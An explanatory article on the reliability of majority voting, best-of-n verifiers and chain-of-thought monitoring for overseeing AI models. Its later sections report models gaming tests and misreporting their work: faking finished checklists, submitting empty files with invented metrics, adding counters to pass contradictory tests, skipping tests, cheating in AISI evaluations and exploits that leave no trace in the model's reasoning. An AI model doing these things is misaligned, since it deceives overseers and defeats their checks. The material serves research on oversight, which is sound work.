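Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gives one of them 60% of the time. In 101 independent samples, that answer gets about 61 votes on average, with a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9. It loses the majority vote only if it gets 50 votes or fewer, which is about two standard deviations below the average, so it wins about 98% of the time.

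| Samples | Chance that the 60% answer wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |

The calculation is the same whether that answer is right or wrong. Both models in the earlier table pick the correct option 40% of the time, but they get very different results from a vote of 101 samples. The first model picks B whenever it is wrong, so the vote returns the correct answer only 2% of the time. The second model's errors are split among three options, so the correct answer gets the most votes about 99% of the time.

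A small change to the prompt can also have a large effect on a vote. If a hint raises a wrong answer's share from 40% to 60% on a question with two options, a single sample is 20 points more likely to be wrong. The chance that a majority vote of 101 samples is wrong rises from 2% to 98%. Taking more samples offers no protection because the same hint is in every prompt.

Hägele and colleagues found that combining samples reduces error-incoherence, but they averaged probabilities instead of counting votes. They drew 320 responses from o4-mini for each GPQA question. Each response gave a probability for every answer option, and they averaged these probabilities over groups of up to 32 responses. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, so averaging 32 responses cut it to about a thirty-second of its original value, while bias stayed the same.

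Averaging can't make the bias worse, but majority voting can. Averaging the first model's 101 answers would reduce its error from 1.20 to 0.72 and still show that 40% of the samples had picked A. A vote returns only B in nearly every case, which raises the error to 1.96. The benefit that Hägele and colleagues measured therefore doesn't automatically carry over to majority voting.

### How often do samples share their errors?

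Samples drawn from the same prompt are statistically independent, but a model can have a misconception that affects most of its answers to a question. Suppose it is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, and its wrong answers to any one question are all the same. Its average accuracy is 60%, but a majority vote over many samples gets only 50% of the questions right, because the most common answer is correct in the first half and wrong in the second.

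*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the effect of such correlation:

variance of the share of correct samples = p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here p is the average accuracy, N is the number of samples, and ρ is the correlation between whether one sample is correct and whether another is. If ρ is zero, the variance shrinks towards zero as N grows, but if ρ is positive, the variance never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. In the example above, ρ is 0.375, so the share of correct samples varies more with 101 samples than it would with three uncorrelated ones.

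*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports the most direct measurements. Althoubi used Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without written reasoning, to compare the two modes in the same model. He drew eight samples for each problem and calculated how often two wrong answers to it matched. For example, if three of five wrong answers are 12, one is 15 and one is 20, three of the ten possible pairs match, so the score is 0.3.

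| Benchmark | 8B, no reasoning | 8B, reasoning | 32B, no reasoning | 32B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

Reasoning made wrong answers more likely to match each other in all ten comparisons. The models made fewer errors when they reasoned, so the errors with and without reasoning came from different sets of problems. When Althoubi used only problems that both modes often got wrong, the pattern held in all nine comparisons with enough data. The large increase for the 32B model on AMC is the least reliable result, because only seven problems qualified.

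This seems to conflict with the finding that longer chains have more scattered errors, but the studies made different comparisons. Althoubi switched reasoning on or off, while Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter chains from models that were already reasoning. Althoubi also cites a study in which forcing a model to continue past its natural stopping point made its answers more varied. Reasoning may therefore make a model's samples agree more at first, and then less once chains get very long, though no experiment here covers the whole range from no reasoning to very long chains.

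The measures also differ, because Althoubi's score ignores correct answers. A model that picks the right option half the time and the same wrong option the other half has an error-incoherence of 50%, but all its errors match.

Reasoning had a second effect that mostly offset the first. It reduced the share of problems where fewer than half of the samples were correct, which puts the vote at risk, from 36.9% to 13.6%. When most samples were right, voting almost always gave the correct answer. When most were wrong, it found the correct answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Overall, reasoning leaves an overseer with fewer problems where the vote is at risk, but on those problems agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

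Althoubi tried seven ways of giving more weight to confident samples, using eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote.

Using different models may not make errors independent either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Weaker models outvoting stronger ones could partly explain why the vote did worse than the best model, but the matching errors suggest that the models also share misconceptions.

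In a long chain, a model may reach an answer early, then check it and reach it again several times. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) explains why counting these repeated answers as votes doesn't protect against error the way separate samples can. Each answer shares most of its preceding reasoning with the one before, so a mistake near the start can affect all of them. Sixteen short chains at least start separately, even if they often go wrong in the same way.

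### What a vote doesn't explain

A majority vote counts answers, and chains can reach the same answer for different reasons. For example, suppose three chains consider whether a company owes a customer compensation, which it does only if their contract was valid and the company broke it:

| | Was the contract valid? | Did the company break it? | Does it owe compensation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
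| Chain 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Chain 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The vote is against compensation, even though two of the three chains conclude that the contract was valid and two conclude that the company broke it. The two chains in the majority give different reasons, and each reason contradicts the other two chains. An overseer who reads only Chain 2 would find a clear explanation of that chain's answer, but not of the vote.

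Samples can also agree for reasons that have little to do with the content of the answer. Althoubi cites an audit in which shuffling the order of multiple-choice options reduced the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%, apparently because some of the samples had agreed on a position in the list. In the same audit, GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. The 48% figure is rough, because the data came from students' separate runs and nobody recorded the exact version of the model.

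The outvoted chains may be the most useful ones to read. If 15 chains recommend paying an invoice and one contains a warning that the supplier's bank details have changed, the vote discards the warning. The system could instead keep every chain and show an overseer the size of the split. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning, a correct answer had more agreement than an incorrect one about 92% of the time on MATH-500 and about 80% of the time on other benchmarks. A split vote is therefore a good reason to read the chains more closely, but agreement isn't reliable enough to justify skipping them when the vote is unanimous.

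### Actions are harder to combine

Hägele and colleagues note that variance typically builds up over a series of actions unless something corrects it, and that real actions are often irreversible. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of its steps has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without one. If it drew three proposals for each step and followed the majority, that chance would rise to about 97% if the mistakes were independent, but only to about 60% if half of them were shared by all three proposals.

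Even this works only if software can tell which proposals match. That is easy when the agent is choosing between two buttons, but three drafts of an email will rarely be identical, and combining half of one plan with half of another may be worse than using either. The vote also has to happen before the agent acts, as in SELF-POT, where the parallel methods compared several plans and carried out only one.

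## What gets through when a flawed checker picks the best of many samples?

A verifier scores each answer separately, so unlike a majority vote, it can choose among answers that don't match. But every extra sample gives a flawed verifier another chance to accept a bad answer or score it too highly. More samples lead to more right answers and more wrong ones when the verifier is a pass-fail test, and can eventually make the average result worse when it gives a numerical score. Several remedies help, but each depends on knowing or guessing where the verifier goes wrong.

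### A test that passes 5% of wrong answers

Suppose a model writes a correct program for some task 5% of the time, and a test suite passes every correct program but also 5% of the wrong ones. The system draws up to n samples and returns the first that passes, or nothing if none does.

Out of 10,000 samples, 500 are right, and all 500 pass. Of the 9,500 wrong ones, 475 pass. So 500 of the 975 passing programs, or about 51%, are right. This share doesn't depend on n, the number of samples drawn, because each sample faces the same test regardless of what came before it. But the chance that at least one sample passes is 1 − 0.9025ⁿ, which rises with n.

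| Samples allowed | Returns a right answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 4.75% | 90.25% |
| 4 | 17.3% | 16.4% | 66.3% |
| 16 | 41.3% | 39.3% | 19.4% |
| 32 | 49.4% | 46.9% | 3.8% |
| No limit | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |

Going from one sample to 32 makes a wrong answer about ten times as likely to reach the user. Someone who checked only the returned answers wouldn't notice any change in their reliability. The figures would be the same if the system drew all n samples and picked a passing one at random. (A vote among the passing answers could do better, provided the wrong ones differ.)

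No number of samples can raise this system's accuracy above 51%, so a stronger model that is right 60% of the time on its first attempt would beat it. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports this pattern on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The study used HumanEval's standard tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to find out which programs really worked. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the standard tests but failed the larger set, and several could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o however many samples they drew. One faulty program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed because the standard tests contained only whole numbers.

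Extra samples are riskier than the table suggests because real sets of problems vary in difficulty. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time on half of the problems and 1% of the time on the other half, with the same test as before. With one sample per problem, 7% of the returned answers are wrong. With no limit on samples, 42% are wrong. The system finishes the easy problems almost immediately, so the extra samples go to the hard ones, where five out of six passing answers are wrong.

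Stroebl and colleagues also gave each right answer one point and subtracted points for each wrong one. With a four-point penalty, the best limit on samples was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even if compute was free. When the penalty was large enough, it was best not to attempt the problems at all. The models are old and people wrote the tests, so the exact limits won't carry over to current systems, but the arithmetic applies to any test that sometimes passes wrong answers.

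Some verifiers avoid the problem. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) contrasts unit tests, which only check how a program behaves when run, with proof checkers, which are more comprehensive. If a checker never passes a wrong answer, extra samples can't cause the system to return one.

### How far best-of-n shifts the output

A verifier that gives scores lets the system compare answers as well as accept or reject them. Best-of-n always returns the highest-scoring sample, so it changes how likely the system is to return each answer. The usual measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become, taken over the answers the system now returns. A KL divergence of zero means the probabilities have not changed.

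To calculate it, rank all the answers that the model might give by their scores, and let u be the share that score no higher than a particular answer. For a random sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n samples falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. The probability density of the winner's position is therefore n × uⁿ⁻¹, which is also how many times more likely best-of-n makes an answer at that position. For the winner, log u is −1/n on average, so the average logarithm is:

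KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

The usual formula for the KL divergence between best-of-n outputs and the model's ordinary outputs, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000, using natural logarithms. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, point out that many papers treat this formula as exact when it is an upper bound. If a model can only say yes or no, with equal probability, and the verifier prefers yes, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.7, while the formula keeps growing with n. The formula is nearly exact when the model is very unlikely to write the same thing twice, which is usually true of chains thousands of tokens long.

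The calculation also gives overseers a simpler limit. The factor n × uⁿ⁻¹ is never more than n, so best-of-16 can make any kind of answer at most 16 times as likely. If a model exploits a flaw in the verifier in one sample out of 1,000, best-of-16 will return that exploit at most 1.6% of the time. With 1,000 samples, the limit rises to 100% and is no longer useful. At least one sample will contain the exploit 63% of the time, and best-of-1,000 will return it if the verifier gives it the top score.

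### Why quality can rise and then fall

Suppose that, apart from this one-in-1,000 exploit, a model's answers range evenly in quality from 0 to 1 and the verifier scores them perfectly. The exploit is worthless, but the verifier scores it above everything else. The average quality of the winner is then 0.999ⁿ × n/(n + 1):

| Samples | KL divergence | Winner is the exploit | Average true quality |
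|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.4% | 0.80 |
| 32 | 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.94 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 22.6% | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63.2% | 0.37 |

At first, drawing more samples mostly yields better honest answers. After about 31 samples, the honest answers improve little, and each new sample mainly adds another chance of drawing the exploit. The verifier's average score keeps rising throughout, so it doesn't reveal the problem.

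Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this rise and fall carefully. Human ratings were too expensive, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it, and used those to choose among samples. The true gain closely followed a simple formula:

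gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data from up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula implies that the gain peaks when the KL divergence is a quarter of the value at which the gain disappears. For example, if the gain disappeared at 60,000 samples, where the divergence is 10, it would have peaked at 32 samples, where the divergence is 2.5.

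Random scoring errors alone don't have to make true quality fall. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow a normal distribution with the same spread. On average, half of any increase in the winner's score is then real and half is error, so true quality keeps rising. A fall requires errors that become more common or more extreme among the highest-scoring answers, like the exploit in the table.

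### Stopping at the peak

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value. By their Theorem 1, as n grows, the average true quality either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows quality to keep rising forever.

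The theorem is also too broad as stated, because it covers any bounded measure of true quality. Suppose answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles by score are right, the top 0.1% are right, and the rest are wrong. Best-of-n accuracy is then 40% with one sample, 61% with three, 7% with 30 and 99% with 5,000, so it changes direction twice. The theorem does hold if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises, which seems a reasonable assumption for many verifiers.

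Under that assumption, there is only one peak to find. Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, uses a calibration set of answers that have both a verifier score and a true score. It converts the verifier scores to percentiles and solves for the n at which another sample would stop helping. In the exploit example, it would choose n = 31. The main difficulty is getting the true scores, which come from people or from a verifier too expensive to use every time. The chosen n also fits only prompts similar to those in the calibration set.

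HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which picks an answer at random with probabilities proportional to e^(λ × score). If three answers score 1, 2 and 3 and λ is 1, their chances are 9%, 24% and 67%. With λ at zero, every sample is equally likely, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. Under softer selection, an answer with an inflated score doesn't always win, but the top-scoring answer is sometimes passed over when it really is the best.

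Khalaf and colleagues first tested these methods on 60,000 responses to one prompt, with a verifier they had deliberately corrupted at the top of its range. When the verifier was wrong about only the top 5% of responses, tuned soft selection achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n, from around 50 samples onward. They then trained small reward models to imitate a larger one and used them to choose among up to 12,600 responses for each of 800 prompts. Where best-of-n's true reward rose and then fell as the number of samples grew, tuning recovered the peak. Some reward models were so poor that tuning couldn't make them useful, and the best setting was to ignore them and return a random sample.

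### Finding the peak without true scores

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, compare the scores of right and wrong answers to explain when extra samples help. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. With few samples, the group that usually scores higher tends to win, but with many, the winner comes from the extreme top of the range, so the result depends on which group has more very high scores.

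If both groups' scores follow normal distributions, quality rises and then falls when right answers have the higher average but wrong answers have the wider spread. The turning point is roughly:

n* = e^((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²))

For example, suppose the checker's scores for right answers average one point higher than its scores for wrong ones and have a standard deviation of 1. If the scores for wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.4, the turning point is at about 23 samples. If it is 1.2, the turning point is at about 270,000 samples, which nobody is likely to reach. If the scores for right answers have the higher average and at least as wide a spread, there is no turning point, and accuracy keeps rising towards 100%.

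Even when drawing more samples makes the chosen answer more accurate, accuracy rises more slowly than coverage (the chance that at least one sample is right) suggests. With a perfect verifier, the chance of failure shrinks exponentially with the number of samples, n. For a model that is right 5% of the time, it is below 1% after 100 samples. With an imperfect score, the chance of failure shrinks only as a power of n. If it fell in proportion to 1/√n, for instance, halving it would take four times as many samples.

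Yano and colleagues tested six reward models on 2,878 problem-model pairs, with 10,000 responses for each pair. Right answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had a wider spread of scores, a pattern that leads to a decline in accuracy as the number of samples grows.

Their remedy is an early-stopping rule that doesn't require knowing which answers are right. After at least 32 samples, it fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores and assumes that the group with the higher average contains the right answers. It stops sampling if the other group has the wider spread and the estimated turning point has passed. This takes very little compute and saves some whenever it stops early. On datasets where accuracy declined with one of the reward models, the rule was more accurate than best-of-n and used far fewer samples. Where accuracy was still rising, it brought no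 improvement, and stopping early there can only reduce accuracy.

The rule can fail badly if wrong answers have the higher average score, because it then labels them as right. The turning point is also very sensitive to the estimated spreads. With 32 samples from a single normal distribution, the estimated spread is typically off by about 12% by chance, and separating two overlapping groups is harder. In the example above, changing one spread by about 12% moves the turning point from 23 to 270,000.

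### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Another approach, which researchers call pessimism, is to be sceptical of high scores where the verifier is likely to be unreliable. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-n gets worse once n is too large for the accuracy of the reward model, and proposes a method that doesn't. The method accepts or rejects samples at random, with better odds for high-scoring ones, but limits how far the output can move from the model's usual answers. Past a certain point, drawing more samples no longer shifts its output towards higher scores.

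They also prove a limit on every selection method. Suppose one in 16 of a model's samples is a good answer, and the reward model's typical error is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the worst case, the chosen answer's true quality then averages at least 0.1 below that of the good answers, however many samples the method uses. The shortfall grows as good answers become rarer or the reward model becomes less accurate.

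Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that the method from Huang and colleagues is too conservative, because it treats all unusual answers alike, including good ones. They instead subtract a separate penalty from each answer's score. A reward model turns an answer into a list of internal numbers before scoring it. Yu and colleagues trained a second, smaller network to predict those numbers for the model's typical answers. When the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unlike anything in the training set, so its score may not be trustworthy:

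adjusted score = reward model's score − λ × prediction error

They generated up to 512 answers per problem with Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. The penalty network learned only from answers to the training problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The table shows each method's accuracy at its best n and at n = 512:

| Selection method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
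| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and also raised the peak. On the two harder test sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best. The combined score still fell by 7.5 points on BIG-Bench Hard, so the penalty didn't make up for a badly wrong reward model.

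Computing the penalty takes about as much compute as scoring the answers with the reward model, and training the penalty network requires example prompts but no human ratings. The penalty's strength needs some tuning. With 512 samples, accuracy on GSM8K still dropped to 72.5% at a strength of 0.2, but stayed at 81.0% at 0.8. A larger penalty network did slightly worse than the small ones, apparently because it had also become good at predicting unusual answers.

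The weakness for oversight is that familiar answers may not be right or honest. If a model makes the same mistake in most of its samples, or usually games a certain test, those answers are typical and the penalty won't screen them out. Some of the benefit seems to come from formatting. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the penalty moved a short, correct answer that followed the requested format from 976th out of 1,000 to first. That is useful on GSM8K, but it doesn't show that the method can recognize a well-formatted wrong answer.

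### Better verifiers

Improving the verifier addresses the cause directly. In the pass-fail example, suppose a second test suite also passes every right program and 5% of wrong ones, with mistakes unrelated to the first suite's. Requiring programs to pass both would raise the share of right answers from 51% to 95%. If both suites passed the same wrong programs, the second would add nothing, so it matters whether the tests check different things.

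A verifier that checks the wrong thing can be worse than a noisy one that checks the right thing. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares seven deliberately degraded verifiers with one that calculates the true reward exactly. A verifier that checked only the outcome gave the worse of two texts the higher score 50.4% of the time, which is about chance. A verifier with 5% noise added to the step that extracts information from the text made this mistake 4.3% of the time.

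Improving a learned verifier with more data brings slow returns. People usually train reward models on pairs of answers labelled with which one is better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive how the achievable gain depends on the number of these comparisons, M, and the KL divergence, K. It grows roughly as:

√(the smaller of log M and K)

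Once K exceeds log M, more samples can't help without more comparisons. Since K grows with log n, the useful number of samples rises at most roughly in proportion to M. The gain rises much more slowly. A 500-fold increase in M, from 600 to 300,000, raises √log M by only 40%.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues treated the preferences of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. They then chose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. When the labels were accurate, the formula explained 97–99% of the variation in the peak gain. But for the smallest model, a formula using log M without the square root fitted almost as well. Under both formulas, each further improvement takes many times as much data as the last.

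### More samples and more violations in robots

These experiments mostly measured wrong answers. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured safety violations by a simulated robot, such as touching a person's hand or a nearby obstacle. At each decision, the robot's model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A verifier used a physics simulator to predict the result of each sequence, then scored the sequence, weighting safety and progress equally. The robot carried out the sequence with the highest score.

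The researchers introduced errors only into the verifier. One version's predictions of object positions were typically off by 10 centimetres in each direction. The other two simulated an arm that responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. The researchers ran each of 60 tasks ten times for every combination of verifier and number of samples.

| Tasks and verifier | Samples | Completed safely | Runs with a violation |
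|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, perfect verifier | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| All tasks, three flawed verifiers | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |
| Hardest tasks near people, arm too responsive | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Placing a banana, arm too unresponsive | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |

Violations increased sharply in some groups of tasks, but the researchers picked those groups after seeing the results, and the banana figures come from only ten runs each. In a larger set of runs on the hardest tasks near people, violations also rose from 13% to 20%. Across all 60 tasks, more samples reduced violations even with flawed verifiers, but only by 1.2 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for the perfect verifier.

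More samples also led the robot to take more unsafe actions that the verifier had predicted were safe. For the verifier with position errors, the researchers tried a stricter rule that first removes every action predicted to be unsafe, then picks the remaining one with the best progress score. This rule chose an unsafe action in 95 decisions with five samples and in 161 with 75. Part of the increase may come from the counting, because the researchers left out decisions where the verifier predicted no action was safe. There were 268 of these with five samples and none with 75. Under the other two errors, choices of unsafe actions predicted to be safe rose from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42. A filter that relies on the same verifier can't remove these actions, because the verifier predicts they are safe.

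Soft selection helped moderately when the verifier misjudged the arm. With 75 samples, the best settings reduced violations from 7.8% to 5.2% for the arm that was too unresponsive and from 9.5% to 7.2% for the one that was too responsive. The benefit was smaller with position errors, and no single setting was best for all three verifiers. Making selection too soft removed most of the benefit of using a verifier.

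The researchers also tried using the true results of saved decisions to reweight the safety and progress scores. On the hardest tasks near people, this led to violations in 2 of 50 runs, compared with 6 of 50 for soft selection with the original weights. But across all the test tasks for the verifier with the unresponsive arm, violations rose from 3.2% to 5.1%. For the verifier with position errors, the procedure set the weight on safety to zero, and violations rose from 8.5% to 9.2%. The fit maximized average true reward, and the noisy safety scores evidently didn't help with that. An overseer who tunes selection for average reward should therefore check violations separately.

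### What the winning chain leaves out

The chain of thought behind the winning answer can show how the model reached that answer, but not why the verifier chose it over the others, because the model wrote the chain before the verifier compared the samples.

This matters most when nobody intended to cheat. The program that converted decimals to whole numbers could easily have been an honest attempt with a careless mistake. A system that keeps sampling until something passes will tend to find mistakes that its tests don't cover. A monitor could read the winning chain, see no mention of the tests and correctly conclude that the model wasn't trying to fool them. The system would still have exploited a gap in the tests through selection, without the model planning it.

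To find out why a sample won, an overseer needs the verifier's scores for all n samples and enough of the losing answers to see what the verifier was rewarding. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a reward model scored 1,000 answers to a question about laundry and gave the highest score to a wrong one. That answer's written working shows the mistake, which was to halve the wrong person's amount, but it doesn't show that the reward model tended to favour long explanations. The researchers could see that tendency only by comparing the scores of different answers.

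## How does one long run exploit a checker?

In a single long run, the model itself can adapt to a flawed verifier, whereas in best-of-n the selection software does this. The model tries something, sees how the verifier responds, works out what scores well and changes its approach. It usually does much of this in writing, so a monitor can often find evidence of it. Written evidence is scarcest when an exploit is so simple, or so familiar from training, that the model doesn't need to work it out.

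### Learning from the score

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, gave OpenAI models tasks where they could get a high reward only by cheating. In one task, this meant editing a checklist to make the user think the model had finished research it hadn't done. After each low-scoring attempt, the model saw its reward and was prompted to reflect on how to improve. It then tried again with the earlier attempts, rewards and reflections still in its context. A small model, gpt-4o-mini, edited the checklist in 2% of these runs, but never in 10,000 independent attempts.

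Selection alone could not have produced that difference. If a behaviour never appears in 10,000 samples, its true rate is very likely below 0.03%, so best-of-16 could return it at most about 0.5% of the time. Feedback can exceed that limit because it changes what the model is likely to write next. With feedback, the rate among the more capable models rose from almost zero to as much as 97%.

The model's reflections can reveal its plan. In an example the researchers picked from a related task, the model first reported honestly that its checklist was incomplete and got a low reward. It then wrote in its reflection that it would claim the checklist was complete, and did so on its second attempt. (This copy of the model had already trained on two easier cheating tasks.) A monitor that read the reflection could have stopped the run before the model lied.

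A model that can read its verifier's code can find an exploit without first failing an attempt. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a run in which DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small prediction model. It read the script that would check its submission and inferred that the script never opened the model file. It then submitted an empty file with made-up but plausible accuracy figures. In its reasoning, it described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints".

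Some exploits fit the tests too closely to be accidents. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in existing programming benchmarks to contradict the instructions, so that a program could pass only by cheating. One altered test expected different outputs for the same input. Claude Sonnet 3.7 added a counter to its program, which made the program return a different answer on the second call. Honest mistakes would almost never produce such a program, however many samples the system drew.

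| | Best-of-n | One long run with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| What the model sees before its next answer | Only the original prompt | Its earlier work and the verifier's response |
| What the score changes | Which answer the software returns | What the model writes next |
| Where an exploit comes from | Any sample that happens to contain one | Trial and error, or a look at the verifier |
| What the reasoning may contain | An honest attempt with a mistake in it | Guesses about the test, a plan or an excuse |

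A model can also plan to cheat in an independent sample if its prompt shows how the test works, and a serial process can exploit a checker without a plan. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) describes a system in which one model edits an essay and another scores each draft. The score can keep rising while the essay's true quality stalls or falls. This could happen even if the editing model only follows the feedback, and its reasoning would then look like ordinary editing.

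### Cheating in AISI's evaluations

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* described how often recent models cheat without being asked to. The models had to hack a simulated computer system to find a hidden string of characters. AISI counted a shortcut to the goal as cheating if it was outside the task's scope or against the rules. Examples include searching the internet for the solution, attacking the computer the model was running on, and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

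All five models in the analysis tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less, so AISI thinks that training methods matter a lot.

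To find the cheating, AISI had a language model read the full record of each run, including the reasoning and actions, and label both individual actions and whole runs. Staff also read transcripts before publishing capability results. As far as they know, no undetected cheating has inflated those results.

A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed much of the cheating. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of cheating cases. The model decides before each action how much to think, so a run can contain a lot of reasoning but none at the step where it cheats. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases. In other cases, models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

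Asking the models afterwards wasn't reliable either. They described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often said the rules allowed it. AISI notes that some may have misunderstood the rules. It doesn't treat cheating as proof that a model intended to deceive, and intent would be hard to establish from a run with no reasoning in it.

### What OpenAI's monitor gained from the reasoning

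Earlier results from OpenAI were more encouraging. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes the training of what was then the company's most advanced model. The model had to write code that passed a set of tests, and it found two exploits that worked in nearly every training environment. One made the program exit before all the tests had run, and the other raised an error that made the testing software skip them.

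The researchers used an older and weaker model, GPT-4o, as the monitor. It caught 60% of these two exploits when it was given only the model's actions, and 95% when it was also given the reasoning. The gain was largest for the early exit, where recall rose from 40% to 93%. The monitor flagged the test-skipping exploit before the human team noticed it. After learning of each exploit, the team fixed the bug that allowed it, and the model's use of it quickly collapsed.

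The monitor also caught exploits specific to one problem. In one run, the model wrote in its reasoning that the tests checked only a certain function and that a genuine solution would be hard. It then reasoned about how to "fudge" the task and made the function always return "true". Without this reasoning, the change might look like a clumsy placeholder.

The 95% figure is compatible with AISI's results because OpenAI's monitor also read the actions, and its recall was measured on two widespread exploits that a simple text search could identify afterwards. Its recall on rarer exploits is unknown.

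Baker and colleagues also used a monitor to filter samples, drawing up to 32 solutions per problem until one passed. Midway through training, the model's reasoning showed its cheating so openly that the monitor often rejected all 32. But a filter like this also selects for the cheating that the monitor is least able to detect. Similarly, a model trained against a monitor of its reasoning can learn to hide its intent while continuing to cheat.

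### Exploits that need no working out

Later work has found that reasoning can fail to reveal an exploit even if nobody trains the model to hide it. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) tested whether this depends on the exploit's complexity. The researchers trained a small model on mathematics problems with the answer leaked in the prompt, either as a plain number, such as 12, or as a calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3. A monitor could catch the exploit when the model had to work out the calculation, but failed when the model could copy the number. In both versions, the model eventually learned to exploit the leak almost every time.

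Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found the same weakness with exploits that a model learns during training. They trained three open models on rewards that contradicted the instructions. One task set a word limit in the prompt but rewarded only answers that exceeded it. The models learned to write up to three times the limit, while their reasoning mostly discussed how to stay within it. In a programming task that rewarded code for passing some tests but not all, some models' reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". Across the tasks, the monitor flagged only 18% of the runs that exploited the reward.

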